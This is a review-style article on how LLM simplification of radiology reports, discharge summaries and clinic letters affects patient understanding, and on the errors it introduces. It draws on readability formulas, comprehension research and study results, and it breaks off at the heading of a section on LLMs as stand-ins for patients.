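# Do large language models help patients understand medical information, and where does simplifying it cost precision?

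## Why patients read medical documents, and what counts as understanding them

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write or rewrite text on request. People ask them to simplify medical texts, which means rewriting them in plainer words and structure while trying to keep their content. Research on this is recent. Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, found 38 studies on radiology reports alone, the earliest from 2022. Krenn, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, found 31 on leaflets and similar materials, none from before 2023. Much of what such studies can show depends on what the researchers accepted as proof that a reader understood the text.

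### Documents from one clinician to another

Clinicians write most of the medical record for other clinicians. A hospital team writes a discharge letter for the family doctor who takes over the patient's care, listing diagnoses, medication changes and tests still to come. A pathologist examines a tissue sample and reports to the surgeon or oncologist who sent it. A radiologist describes a scan in great anatomical detail for whoever requested it. Clinic notes are a doctor's working record, which colleagues consult later.

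The shorthand in these documents is brief and precise for clinicians. An emergency doctor understands "No acute intracranial abnormality" to mean that the scan shows no fresh bleed or other sudden problem inside the skull, though there may be old or slow changes. A patient who takes "acute" to mean "severe" would think the scan shows no severe abnormality.

Clinicians may also write differently when they know patients will read their reports. Alabed and colleagues describe a worry among radiologists that some of them will omit a minor finding to avoid questions, though it could matter years later, or will hint at cancer by recommending referral to a multidisciplinary meeting instead of naming it. Such reports would be less precise even before anyone simplified them.

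### How patients came to read their results first

Americans have long had a right to see their medical records, but they often couldn't see laboratory and imaging results until a clinician had looked at them. The 21st Century Cures Act, passed in 2016, prohibits "information blocking", meaning practices that interfere with access to electronic health information. Its regulations took effect for providers in April 2021. According to guidance from ONC (2021), the federal health IT office that wrote them, a provider would probably break the rule if its policy was to delay laboratory results for any length of time so that a clinician could review them or tell the patient first.

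ONC (2021) explained that providers need not release anything proactively, but must respond promptly once a patient asks. Many people describe the Act as a duty to publish everything at once, and Alabed and colleagues write that it "mandates immediate release", which goes a little too far. This difference matters less in practice, because a result that is ready but missing when a patient logs in to the portal (the website or app that shows patients their own record) probably counts as interference too. Many organisations therefore release results automatically as soon as they are ready.

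Immediate release remains the norm, but Texas and Kentucky impose a 72-hour hold on pathology and radiology reports that are reasonably likely to show cancer, and on tests that could reveal genetic markers. Their legislators acted after physicians testified about patients who had learned of a cancer from a phone notification (Reed Smith, *Information blocking rules update*). The federal health department, HHS, proposed a more flexible exception in 2024 that would have let providers follow each patient's stated preference about timing. It moved to withdraw the proposal in December 2025, over the objections of the American College of Radiology (Reed Smith, *The rise and withdrawal of the Requestor Preferences Exception*). HHS put off the information-blocking proposals when it finalised its health IT rule in October 2026 (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*).

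A separate, older US right under the privacy law HIPAA lets patients request copies of their records. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that a new rule cuts the time providers have to answer from 30 calendar days to 15, with one possible extension, and lets patients send their electronic records to a health app of their choice free of charge. The rule takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice from GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, and providers then have 180 days to comply.

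In the UK and the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to access the data that organisations hold about them. Software has been as important as law in making this right usable. Patients in the UK can open radiology reports and other test results in the NHS App, the health service's portal.

### Who reads early, and how well they think they understood

In a nationally representative US survey, 68.6% of adults with access to their records had viewed immediately released results before hearing from a clinician. The sample represents nearly 175 million people. These figures, the best on the question, come from a paper by Bather and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open* (August 2026), as reported in Medical Economics' *Most patients view test results before hearing from a physician* (2026). The paper used the National Cancer Institute's Health Information National Trends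 Survey, conducted on paper and online between March and September 2024.

*Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals* (Richwine, 2026) reports two other figures from the same survey. The first, 57.6%, is a share of all 6,045 respondents with a recent test result, including those who never opened a portal. The second, 76%, is a share of those who had used one in the past year. All three figures are compatible because each has a different denominator. Only 28% of the patients remembered anyone giving them a choice about seeing results before a clinician could discuss them.

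The survey then had these early readers rate how well they understood what the results showed and what they meant for their care. HealthDay's *More than 2 in 3 patients view test results before their doctor* gives the full spread:

| Self-rated understanding | Share of early viewers |
|---|---|
| Very well | 34.9% |
| Well | 31.7% |
| Fairly well | 26.8% |
| Poorly | 6.6% |

The same survey answers give different estimates of poor understanding, depending on where one draws the line. Bather and colleagues counted only the lowest answer as poor comprehension, which puts the problem at about one reader in fifteen. Richwine also counted "fairly well" as a failure to understand, and so reported that 66% understood, which leaves one reader in three who did not. The question itself is also a problem, because it combines what a result showed with what it meant for the patient's care. Someone who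 knows their potassium is high but has no idea whether to do anything about it has no answer that fits well.

In the same survey, 89% of respondents found the information in their portal easy to understand in general, and 89% said that their clinicians usually or always explained things clearly. Compared with these figures, the 66% suggests that test results are harder to understand. It is difficult to say how much harder, because Richwine could not separate normal results from abnormal ones, and a page of normal values takes little effort to understand.

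The ratings may also reflect confidence as much as understanding, and Richwine warns that they could overstate what patients grasped. One pattern in the data weakly supports this. Self-rated understanding did not differ significantly by education (69% of college graduates and 62% of people without a high school diploma said they understood), but it differed widely by digital literacy (77% in the top quartile and 53% in the bottom). The digital literacy score also comes from self-ratings, such as whether people find new technology frustrating, so confident people may simply rate themselves highly on both.

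*Perspectives of patients about immediate access to test results* (Steitz, Turer, Lin and colleagues, 2023), an earlier survey at several sites, found that most respondents preferred to get results through the portal even if they saw them before talking to a professional. This was also true of people with abnormal results, although their odds of reporting worry were 2.7 times those of people with normal results. Richwine also cites earlier work in which patients who viewed results immediately sent nearly twice as many messages to their clinicians. Patients want the document and then want someone to explain it, and some now ask a chatbot.

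### Health literacy and the sixth-grade recommendation

Health literacy is a person's ability to find, understand and use health information. It covers more than reading, because someone may follow every sentence of a leaflet and still not know which clinic to call. Krenn and colleagues note that people with higher health literacy tend to manage chronic disease better.

Reading level is an estimate of how hard a text is, which readability formulas calculate from features such as sentence and word length. The American Medical Association and the US National Institutes of Health recommend that patient education materials stay at or below sixth grade, the level of a child of eleven or twelve. Most materials are well above that level. Krenn and colleagues cite analyses that found averages from eighth grade to fifteenth (university level), with no improvement between 2001 and 2022. In the UK,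 Alabed and colleagues put the average reading age at about nine and report that 40% of adults struggle with health content. At face value, a leaflet that met the American target would still be too hard for the average British adult.

The recommendation is for education materials and fits medical records less well. A leaflet about heart failure applies to everyone with the condition, and if it omits something, patients can find it in another leaflet or on a website. A discharge letter contains facts about one patient, who may have no other written source for them.

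### Three things a model can do with a letter

An invented discharge letter for a patient with heart failure, a condition in which the body can retain fluid, includes this line: "Furosemide 40 mg OD. Daily weights. If >2 kg gain in 3/7, increase to 80 mg OD and contact HF nurse." Furosemide makes the body get rid of water, "OD" means once a day, and "3/7" is British shorthand for three days.

This simplified version of the line keeps all of its content: "Take 40 mg of furosemide, your water tablet, once a day. Weigh yourself every day. If you gain more than 2 kg within three days, take 80 mg once a day instead and contact your heart failure nurse." It is more than 50% longer than the original, which is usual when a writer spells out abbreviations.

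Summarising means choosing which information to keep. "You are going home on a water tablet and should keep an eye on your weight" is a fair summary of the line, but it doesn't tell a patient who has gained 2.5 kg by Wednesday what to do. Summarising is also different from simplifying, since a summary can still be in jargon and a simplified text can be long.

With question answering, what patients learn depends on knowing what to ask. A perfect answer to "What is furosemide for?" need not mention the weighing.

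Researchers try to study simplification, summarisation and chatbot conversation separately. Alabed and colleagues excluded studies that looked only at conversations with a chatbot, and studies in which a model summarised findings without simplifying them for patients. Someone who pastes a letter into an LLM and types "explain this" hasn't specified which they want, and may get a mixture of all three.

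### Four tests of whether the patient understood

The same line about furosemide shows how differently a researcher can check understanding.

Perceived understanding is the reader's own rating of how well they understood. For example, a patient reads the instruction and rates the statement "I understood how to take my water tablets" five out of five. This rating is easy to collect, and it matters in its own right because people who feel lost may stop reading. The national survey also collected it. But a patient who thinks the 80 mg is a single extra dose could also give a five.

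Measured comprehension is how well patients answer questions about a document. For example, a researcher asks a patient who still has the letter in hand, "You weighed 80 kg on Monday and 82.5 kg on Wednesday. What should you do?" The correct answer is to take the higher dose and contact the nurse. The result depends a good deal on the question. "How many milligrams do you take each day?" only requires finding a number on the page, so a study made up of such questions could report excellent comprehension among people who would get the weight question wrong.

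To test recall, the researcher takes the letter away and asks again, perhaps a week later. Patients who can reread the instructions at home have less need to remember the doses, but they still need to remember to weigh themselves every morning, because nothing else will prompt them to reread the letter.

Acting correctly means that the patient weighs themselves daily, notices the gain, takes 80 mg and makes contact. A researcher could check this with a weight diary, a tablet count and the nurse's log. This is the outcome people care about, but it is the hardest to attribute to a text because the patient also needs scales, enough tablets and a nurse who answers the phone. A patient may understand everything and still be unable to follow the instructions without scales. A daughter may also take care of everything for a patient who understands nothing.

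A good score on one of these tests is only weak evidence of a good score on the others. For simplified text, the most important gap is probably between readers' ratings and their comprehension, because a fluent paragraph can make readers feel sure of a point it misstates or omits.

### Interpretability

All four tests examine the reader. Interpretability, in the sense that matters for a patient's document, concerns the text: whether a reader can tell from it what was found, how certain the finding is, to whom it applies and what follows. (AI researchers use the same word for the study of a model's inner workings, which is a different subject.)

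An invented line from a lung scan report has all four elements: "5 mm nodule, likely benign. Repeat CT at 12 months if high risk." The finding is a nodule, "likely" gives the certainty, "if high risk" limits who needs the second scan, and the second scan is what follows. But patients can't tell from this line whether they are at high risk. A good simplified version would explain what puts someone in that group, or at least tell the patient to ask.

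Suppose a model rewrites the line as "The scan found a small spot on your lung, which is harmless." Patients will understand this sentence, rate it highly, answer questions about it correctly and remember it. But it is more certain than the radiologist's line and leaves out the condition and the second scan. A researcher who bases the comprehension questions on the new version will record a complete success, even though patients can no longer answer half the questions that could be written from the original.

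## Why simpler text should help, and how it can lose meaning

The rewritten nodule line was easier to read partly because its words were plainer and partly because it contained less information. Only the second change can deprive the reader of something useful. Cognitive load theory, which comes from research on teaching, helps distinguish the two. Fuzzy-trace theory, which comes from research on memory and decisions, is more useful for working out how much detail a patient needed.

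### What removing jargon can and can't do

Educational psychologists have developed cognitive load theory since the 1980s. It starts from working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. People can hold only a few new things there at once, and only briefly, but the limit more or less disappears for things they already know. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) uses the word "characteristics" as an example. A fluent reader takes it in as one item, while someone learning to read English has to assemble it from a row of squiggles. Similarly, a cardiologist reads "pericardial effusion" as one item and already knows the usual causes, but most patients see two unfamiliar words.

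Intrinsic load is the complexity of the material itself for a particular reader. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented, for example in unexplained abbreviations. Germane load is the working memory that readers devote to intrinsic load in order to understand the material. Sweller and his co-authors used to treat germane load as a separate quantity that replaced any extraneous load a teacher removed. They changed their minds because reducing extraneous load also reduced total load in many experiments, which shouldn't happen if germane load replaces it. *Can students benefit from prompting during experimentation?* explains that some researchers now keep only intrinsic and extraneous load. This dispute matters little for patient letters, since both sides agree that extraneous load is the part worth removing.

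Intrinsic load rises with "element interactivity", the number of things a reader must hold in mind together because they are logically related (*Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials*). In the furosemide instruction from the invented discharge letter, "OD" and "3/7" add extraneous load, which a model can remove by spelling them out. The patient must still connect a weight gain, a limit of 2 kg, a period of three days, a new dose and a call to the nurse. A list of ten appointments is longer but less complex in this sense, because the patient can deal with each appointment separately.

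Sweller and colleagues hold that intrinsic load changes only if the content or the reader's knowledge changes. Replacing "OD" with "once a day" changes neither, so it lowers only extraneous load. This frees working memory, which helps a great deal when jargon was the main obstacle but not much when the conditions in the text were the hard part. A good explanation can also lower intrinsic load by teaching the reader something. The only other way to lower it is to leave content out. Readers who see only the new version can't tell which of these changes made it easy, and this may be one reason easy text can leave people overconfident.

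### When the gist is enough

According to fuzzy-trace theory, people store what they read in two forms at once: the exact words and numbers (verbatim) and the bottom-line meaning (gist). The gist lasts longer in memory, and adults tend to decide by the simplest gist that settles the matter, often a category such as "safe" or "risky". Extracting a gist takes knowledge because it is an interpretation. A patient who reads "potassium 5.9" without knowing whether that is high has an exact number but no gist.

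Edelson and Reyna (2023), in *Providing the Gist of Medical Expertise in the Context of Laws*, apply the theory to patients who see results before a clinician has explained them. They imagine someone who opens blood test results on a Friday evening, finds several values flagged as high or low, and has nobody to ask until Monday. They propose giving patients the gist, with easy access to the details behind it, and think it is a mistake to see this as a choice between overwhelming patients and withholding information.

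They also describe a nine-page decision aid for parents about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, which includes two bullet points on a serious complication that affects perhaps one child in a million. They object that parents can read all of it and still miss the main point, that the benefits far outweigh the risks. A faithful plain-language translation would have the same fault.

Patients mostly need the gist when they are deciding whether to worry, whether to call someone, or which of two treatments they prefer. They need exact detail when they have to act on it or pass it on, such as a dose, a date, the weight at which to call the nurse, or the name of the drug that caused a rash. Often they need both. *The effect of a supplementary (‘gist-based’) information leaflet on colorectal cancer knowledge*, a randomised trial, used a leaflet that paired a verbal label with the number, as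 in "most people [98 out of 100]".

This creates a problem with judging simplified text by its fidelity to the original. If patients need an interpretation and the clinician's document has none, a helpful version has to add one. Edelson and Reyna want experts to supply the interpretation and researchers to vet it. They doubted that AI could supply it, arguing that it processes information literally and misses context. Current LLMs readily offer bottom lines, so the doubt about literalness looks dated. The doubt about context is still serious, because a discharge letter or scan report contains only some of what a doctor knows about the patient.

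### Six things a model does to a sentence

Simplifying is a handful of small operations, repeated many times. The examples in this table are invented.

| Operation | Original | Simplified | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping a term | Suspicious for malignancy | Signs of cancer | The hedge |
| Swapping a term | Ulcerative colitis | An inflamed bowel | The name to look up or tell another doctor |
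| Splitting a sentence | Repeat scan in 3 months if cough persists | You have a cough. You will have another scan in 3 months. | The condition |
| Defining | Atypical cells | Atypical cells (cells turning into cancer) | The chance that they are harmless |
| Reordering | New 4 mm lung nodule. Liver cyst unchanged since 2023. | Lung and liver: a small spot and a cyst, no change since 2023 | The comparison: the nodule is new |
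| Deleting | HbA1c 58 mmol/mol, previously 71 | Your long-term blood sugar has improved | The numbers: 58 is still above the usual target |
| Deleting | Effective in adults under 65 | The treatment works | The population |
| Adding reassurance | Thyroid mildly enlarged, ultrasound advised | Your thyroid is a little large, which is usually nothing to worry about | The radiologist's own level of concern |

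*Med-EASi* (2023), a dataset of medical texts with labelled edits, distinguishes replacement, which removes the original term, from elaboration, which usually keeps the term and explains it. Elaboration is safer for a patient who will have to repeat the diagnosis to someone else, but it makes the text longer, and the explanation can be wrong. In *Improving Health Literacy through Lay Summarization of Radiological Reports* (2026), small models used outside definitions of medical terms, and wrong matches added information that the report didn't support.

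*Dancing Between Success and Failure* (2023), an edit-by-edit evaluation of simplified general-interest texts, found that splitting sentences was the easiest operation for every model tested. In medical text, however, splitting a sentence can lose the words that join its halves, such as "if", "unless" and "until".

The oldest worry about simplifying text is that it deletes information. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (2022) examined the reference simplifications in two standard collections of non-medical text. Deletion errors were far more common than insertion errors, and they were worse where the simplified sentence was much shorter. In one pattern, the main clause disappears and a secondary clause takes its place. A medical equivalent would be shortening "The mass has grown, although it remains confined to the kidney" to "The mass remains confined to the kidney," which is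 true but omits the growth.

LLMs, by contrast, seem to lean towards adding content. The edit-by-edit evaluation found that models elaborate where human writers generalise. *Health Text Simplification* (2024), on cancer education materials, found that GPT-4 added new content much more often than human annotators (about 10.6%) or Llama models trained for the task (5.9%).

Newer models still have trouble with qualifying words. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) changed terms in the conclusions of 300 CT and MRI reports, such as "mild" to "severe", and checked whether the patient summaries reflected the changes. The strongest summariser they tested, GPT-5-mini, missed 8.1% of changes to the name of a disease or abnormality, 21.2% of changes to descriptors such as "substantial", 22.3% of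 changes to words of certainty, and 23.7% of changes to anatomical terms. It missed 52.2% of changes involving "suspicious", though there were only 46 of these.

These rates are probably too high for some words, because another LLM listed the differences between the two summaries and a program then searched that list for the swapped term. A summary that turned "suspicious" into "worrying" could count as a miss even though it kept the meaning. I still expect the ranking to hold roughly, since a disease name is the hardest thing in a report to overlook.

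### The Munich report, line by line

*AI helps cancer patients better understand CT reports* (2025), a press release from the Technical University of Munich, shows a passage from a real scan report beside its simplified version. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote the simplified version for a trial in April and May 2025, in which patients found simplified reports much easier to understand than the originals. Yee, in *LLMs improve patient comprehension of oncologic CT reports*, reproduces the trial's figure of the case. The patient had metastatic nonseminoma, a testicular-type cancer that had spread, and the caption describes the example as free of errors.

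The original begins, "The cardiomediastinal silhouette is midline," which means that the outline of the heart and the structures around it is in its normal place. The next sentence, "The cardiac chambers are normally opacified", means that the contrast dye filled the heart as it should. The published simplified passage leaves out both findings. Most patients wouldn't miss them, and dropping normal findings is a reasonable way to shorten a report.

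The original later reads, "A small pericardial effusion is noted." The model's version was, "The report notes a small amount of fluid around your heart." This is a good translation because it keeps the size and makes clear that the finding comes from the report. But it drops the term "pericardial effusion", so if the patient later mentions "fluid on the heart" to another doctor, that doctor could take it to mean heart failure. Adding the term in brackets would have fixed that.

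The model then added, "This is a common finding", which has no equivalent in the published original. It may well be true, since small effusions often turn up on scans and are often harmless. But a patient needs to know whether it is common among people like them, and in someone with metastatic cancer the fluid can also come from the cancer or its treatment. The sentence also directly follows "The report notes", so a patient could easily take it for the radiologist's opinion.

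The last addition, "your doctor will determine if it needs any attention", is a prediction about what the doctor will do. The line is sensible and calming if the doctor does look into it, but it gives the patient a reason not to ask if the doctor overlooks it. It also leaves out what to do in the meantime, for example if the patient becomes breathless.

The model replaced two normal findings about the heart with a general reassurance of its own. Neither version tells the patient whether the fluid is new, which is probably the most useful thing to know, and rewording could not add it.

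One can defend the additions, since a kind doctor might say much the same on the phone. Fuzzy-trace theory also implies that "fluid around your heart" isn't much use to a patient without some interpretation. But the doctor would know the patient's history and could answer questions.

Whether the additions count as errors depends on the definition. The Munich radiologists found inappropriate additions in 3% of the simplified reports, and evidently didn't object to this one. Paschali and colleagues counted any new finding, description or recommendation as a hallucination, which would probably include the Munich lines. Of 100 such additions, 45 were unsupported follow-up recommendations, 15 were added reasoning, 12 were added expressions of confidence, and only two were invented diseases or abnormalities. Additions like the Munich ones are therefore typical, and a low error rate may only mean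 that the reviewers accepted them.

### Where the gains and losses should fall

If cognitive load theory is right, simplification should help most with content that has a lot of jargon but isn't complex, such as a list of medicines or appointments. Each item can be understood on its own, so little difficulty remains once the abbreviations are removed.

*Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients’ Medical Comprehension* (Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with 48 actors trained to play patients. Between May and September 2024, they read a hospital letter and a GPT-4 version of it, in random order, and answered open questions with the text in front of them. With the GPT-4 version, the share of key points they reported in full rose from 50.8% to 66.9% for medication and from 39.2% to 49.4% for follow-up tasks. The smaller rise for lifestyle and managing the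 disease, from 39.7% to 42.6%, could be due to chance. The points that most readers missed even in the GPT-4 version mostly linked a symptom to an action or a risk to a condition.

Another result from the same experiment fits the theory less well. The gain was about the same for key points that readers only had to find (6.6 percentage points) and those they had to understand (7.8 points). The researchers didn't measure cognitive load, so the theory is their interpretation of the pattern. Because GPT-4 dropped five of the 72 key points from its letters, the main analysis excluded those points for both versions and so covers only the content GPT-4 kept.

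Simplification should lose the most meaning where several conditions, uncertain findings or conditional instructions interact. For example, a patient may be told to stop a blood thinner before an operation, for a period that depends on kidney function, and to restart it unless there is bleeding. The parts of this instruction depend on each other more than the details of an appointment do, so changing or omitting one can alter the meaning of the rest. The user's request may also make such losses more likely. Once a model has replaced the jargon, it can't make a conditional instruction much simpler without explaining it at length or cutting a condition, and a request for something short and easy discourages the longer explanation.

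Experienced patients should gain less from simpler text than newly diagnosed ones, because they already know many of the terms. Someone who has taken furosemide for ten years doesn't need a definition of it, and may find the doctor's original wording quicker to use.

An average score over a whole document would hide most of these differences.

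## What readability scores and ratings show

Most studies of simplified medical text report an average readability score for the text or an average rating from readers or clinicians. Few ask readers to answer a question about the text. *Generative AI/LLMs for Plain Language Medical Information* (Pal, Wangmo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 studies from 2023 and 2024, only three of which involved patients. *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found five randomised trials among 96 studies of LLMs in health care communication.

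### What the Flesch-Kincaid formula counts

J. Peter Kincaid and his team developed the most widely used readability formula for the US Navy in 1975. It estimates the American school grade a reader needs to follow a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

"The scan shows new cancer" and "The scan shows no new cancer" mean opposite things, but both have a Flesch-Kincaid grade of about 0.52, a level that a child who has just started school could read. The first has five words and six syllables, so its grade is 0.39 × 5 + 11.8 × 6/5 − 15.59. The second has six words and seven syllables, so its grade is 0.39 × 6 + 11.8 × 7/6 − 15.59.

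The formula can also reward a worse simplification. All the sentences in this table are invented.

| Text | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| You will have another scan in three months if you still have a cough. | 14 | 1.14 | 3.4 |
| You have a cough. You will have another scan in three months. | 6 | 1.17 | 0.5 |
| You have fluid around your heart. | 6 | 1.33 | 2.5 |
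| You have fluid around your heart (pericardial effusion). | 8 | 2.00 | 11.1 |

Dropping the condition from the instruction about the cough lowers its reading grade by almost three levels. Adding the medical term to the sentence about fluid around the heart would help the patient talk to another doctor, but it raises the sentence from second grade to eleventh. These effects are in the same direction but smaller in a full report, because the formula averages over the whole text. An unexplained abbreviation such as "OD" counts as a short word, so it makes a text look easier.

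Other formulas use similar measures. The Gunning Fog index and the SMOG grade (Simple Measure of Gobbledygook) count words of three or more syllables, and the Automated Readability Index counts characters. These formulas have some basis in how people read. G. Harry McLaughlin, who published SMOG in 1969, compared it with the school grades of readers who had fully understood a set of test passages, and its standard error was about 1.5 grades. In ordinary prose, long words and sentences tend to go with difficult ideas, but a writer or model aiming for a low grade can shorten both without making the ideas clearer.

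Readability formulas can rank the same texts differently. In *How useful are post consultation letters to patients?* (2006), hospital consultants dictated one letter to the family doctor and another to the patient. The patient letters were easier on Flesch Reading Ease but slightly harder on Flesch-Kincaid (grade 11.0, against 10.7 for the letters to family doctors). Both formulas use sentence length and word length, but Reading Ease gives word length relatively more weight. The consultants wrote to patients in a chatty style, probably with shorter words and longer sentences.

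### Writing to a target grade

An early study from New York shows how much text can be lost when aiming for a reading grade. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language*, Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues (2024) took 50 hospital discharge summaries from June 2023 and had GPT-4 rewrite them that summer. They had refined the prompt for six weeks, aiming at a sixth-grade reading level. The average grade fell from 11.0 to 6.2, and the average length fell from 1,520 words to 338.

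Two physicians scored both versions with PEMAT, a checklist for patient materials that covers clarity, organisation, layout and visual aids. The score rose from 13% to 81%. No patient took part in the scoring, so it is not direct evidence of understanding, although people often cite such scores that way. Both physicians had also helped to write the prompt.

Another 25 doctors in training checked the new versions against the originals, with two reviewing each summary. They rated the summary completely correct in 54 of the 100 reviews and raised a safety concern in 18. In the 46 reviews where they found some inaccuracy, they described omissions in 24 and invented content in four. One summary gave chest pain as the reason for coming to hospital, though the record never mentioned it. Another said that the hospital "gave water pills for heart problems", which suggested a flare-up of heart failure,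 but the patient had only restarted their usual medicines. The two reviewers agreed on whether a summary was completely correct only 48% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

Zaretsky and colleagues thought the prompt had caused many of the omissions, because short sentences and a short document leave little room to explain a complicated illness. They considered omissions less risky than invented details, since patients can still open the original. But a patient who turned to the simplified version because the original was unreadable may not go back to it.

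The trade-off also appeared with GPT-4o, a later model than the GPT-4 of 2023. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, the model simplified 20 cardiology summaries, either whole or one segment at a time. Medical experts agreed that the simplified versions were complete in 78% of ratings for the whole-summary method and 92% for the segment method. They agreed that patients would be able to understand them in 88% and 97% of ratings, respectively, but the researchers didn't test this with patients.

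Krenn and colleagues found the same gap in 31 studies of leaflets and other education materials. All of the studies used a readability formula, but none tested lay readers. The models often missed the reading grade level requested in the prompt. GPT-4 reached a fifth-grade target in two of seven attempts and a sixth-grade target in eight of twelve.

Four of the 31 studies compared readability with accuracy and with experts' judgement of whether a patient would understand the text. In total, across five models, at least one readability score improved in 24 of 25 analyses, but the experts judged the text understandable in only 5 of 16. Errors don't explain the difference, because GPT-4's texts contained no factual errors in any of the six analyses but were judged understandable in only three. The experts may have been too strict or too lenient, since health professionals are poor at predicting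 what lay people understand.

Some researchers also used software to compare the content of the texts, and it rated GPT-4's versions as highly similar or nearly identical to the originals. The software uses latent semantic analysis, which is based on the words a text contains and ignores their order, so it would probably rate the two sentences about cancer as nearly identical too. Automated metrics also failed to predict comprehension in a comparison of AI summaries with plain-language summaries written by people.

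### How readers and clinicians rated radiology reports

The largest collection of ratings is the meta-analysis of radiology reports by Alabed and colleagues. They searched up to November 2025 and included 38 studies, with 12,922 simplified reports assessed by 387 lay people and 121 clinicians. Of these studies, 35 used OpenAI's GPT models, most often GPT-4. The total number of reports is a little misleading, because 6,174 come from a single study of MRI reports with two clinicians and no lay readers. Lay people's ratings of understanding cover 1,111 simplified reports.

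On a scale from 1 to 5, lay readers rated their understanding of the original reports at 2.16 on average, and of the simplified reports at 4.04. Alabed and colleagues call this an 87% improvement, but a percentage means little on a scale that starts at 1. On a scale from 0 to 4, the same answers would give an improvement of 162%. The difference in points is a better summary. It averaged 2.00 in the studies that had ratings of both versions (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 2.46).

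The studies varied widely around that average. Their I², an estimate of how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance, was 89.3%. Gains in individual studies ranged from 0.66 to 2.96 points. Results also differed between the two studies that randomly assigned patients to one version or the other, with a gain of 0.66 using Bard, an early Google model, and 2.90 in a study of CT reports in cancer care. Simplified reports scored higher in every study, so it's fairly safe to say that readers feel they understand them better, but the gain at any particular hospital could differ considerably from the two-point average.

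All of these figures are self-ratings, and the studies in this pool didn't test whether readers could say what their scan had found. Readers could often guess which version came from an LLM by its style. They were also younger and better educated than patients in general. In the one study that asked about trust, 32 patients trusted the radiologist's version slightly more than the LLM's (4.48 against 4.09).

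Readability improved for every type of scan:

| Type of scan | Grade of originals | Grade of simplified reports | Pooled drop in grades | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 13.4 | 7.3 | 6.2 | 7 |
| X-ray | 12.4 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 5 |
| MRI | 12.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 7 |

The simplified reports are still more than a grade above the American recommendation for patient education materials. The grades for the original reports are also rough, because radiology reports are full of abbreviations, numbers and odd punctuation, and software has trouble detecting where sentences end.

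Clinicians gave the simplified reports an average of 4.45 out of 5 for accuracy (27 studies) and 4.53 for completeness (14 studies). Their average ratings were lower for whether a report was suitable to release to the patient (3.93, 3 studies) and whether it had no potential for harm (3.79, 6 studies). The comparison is loose because few studies asked the last two questions, but a clinician can easily find a report accurate and still hesitate to send it.

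An average can also hide rare, serious mistakes. If clinicians gave 99 reports a 5 and one dangerous report a 1, the average would be 4.96. Counting errors is more informative, and 17 of the 38 studies did so. In 13 studies, the pooled rate of inaccurate, missing or invented information was 7.2%. The pooled rate of clinically significant errors was 0.9%, but this comes from two studies, which found such errors in 38 of 4,037 reports.

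Simplified radiology reports were often longer than the originals, because the models added definitions, explanations and analogies. Flesch-Kincaid grades don't reflect this, since the formula uses only the average number of words per sentence and syllables per word. A discharge summary that GPT-4 has cut to a quarter of its length can get the same grade as a scan report that it has expanded. The shortened summary is more likely to leave out information, while the expanded report gives patients more to read and more added material to trust without checking.

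### Clinic letters, where scores and ratings disagree

Evidence on outpatient letters is much more limited. In *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, Sheldon, Wadodkar and colleagues (2026) found seven studies of letters that AI had written, simplified or expanded. They judged the certainty of the evidence to be very low for every main outcome.

In one of the seven studies, GPT-3.5 rewrote 70 real letters from hand surgery clinics to make them easier for patients to understand, but their average reading grade level rose from 9.2 to 11.3. GPT-4 did better, but its letters weren't significantly easier to read than the clinicians' letters.

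Of the studies, *Evaluating ChatGPT for converting clinic letters into patient-friendly language* (Cork and Hopcroft, 2025) shows the clearest disagreement between readability scores and readers. Consultants in eight specialties wrote fictional letters in their normal style, though Sheldon and colleagues describe the letters as real. ChatGPT-4 then rewrote the 23 letters for a British patient with average reading ability. The Flesch-Kincaid grade barely changed, and three other readability scores showed no significant change. Only the Gunning Fog index improved significantly, from a reading age of 17 to 16.

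Fifteen lay readers nevertheless rated their overall understanding at 4.46 out of 5 for the converted letters and 3.12 for the originals. They also felt less need for a medical professional to explain the converted letters (2.23 against 3.67). Each reader saw only one version of each letter.

Cork and Hopcroft attribute the mismatch to how ChatGPT-4 simplified the letters. It explained things more fully, which lengthened the average letter from 244 words to 348. They think the sentences also got longer, which would raise the grade level even as the words became simpler. If so, readers benefited from explanations that made the readability scores worse.

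But the readers may also have liked the new letters for other reasons. Nearly all the originals addressed a doctor and all the converted letters addressed the patient, so readers could easily guess which was which. Ratings of the two letters that consultants had originally written to patients rose just as sharply, from 2.79 to 4.38, which counts against this explanation, though two letters are very few. The survey didn't test readers on the letters' content, so it can't show whether they understood the new letters better or just found them more pleasant to read. The readers were also an unusual group: nine were 65 or older, eight had a degree, and all spoke English as their first language.

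A third study in the review compared letters that ChatGPT-4o produced from recordings of four scripted dermatology consultations with letters written by people. The AI letters generally scored as harder to read, but two dermatologists preferred them (4.59 against 3.52 out of 5). They also contained 93% of the relevant information, compared with 59% for the human letters, which may be part of why they were harder to read. In a study from Turin, readability scores hardly differed between original and simplified letters.

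### LLMs as stand-ins for patients

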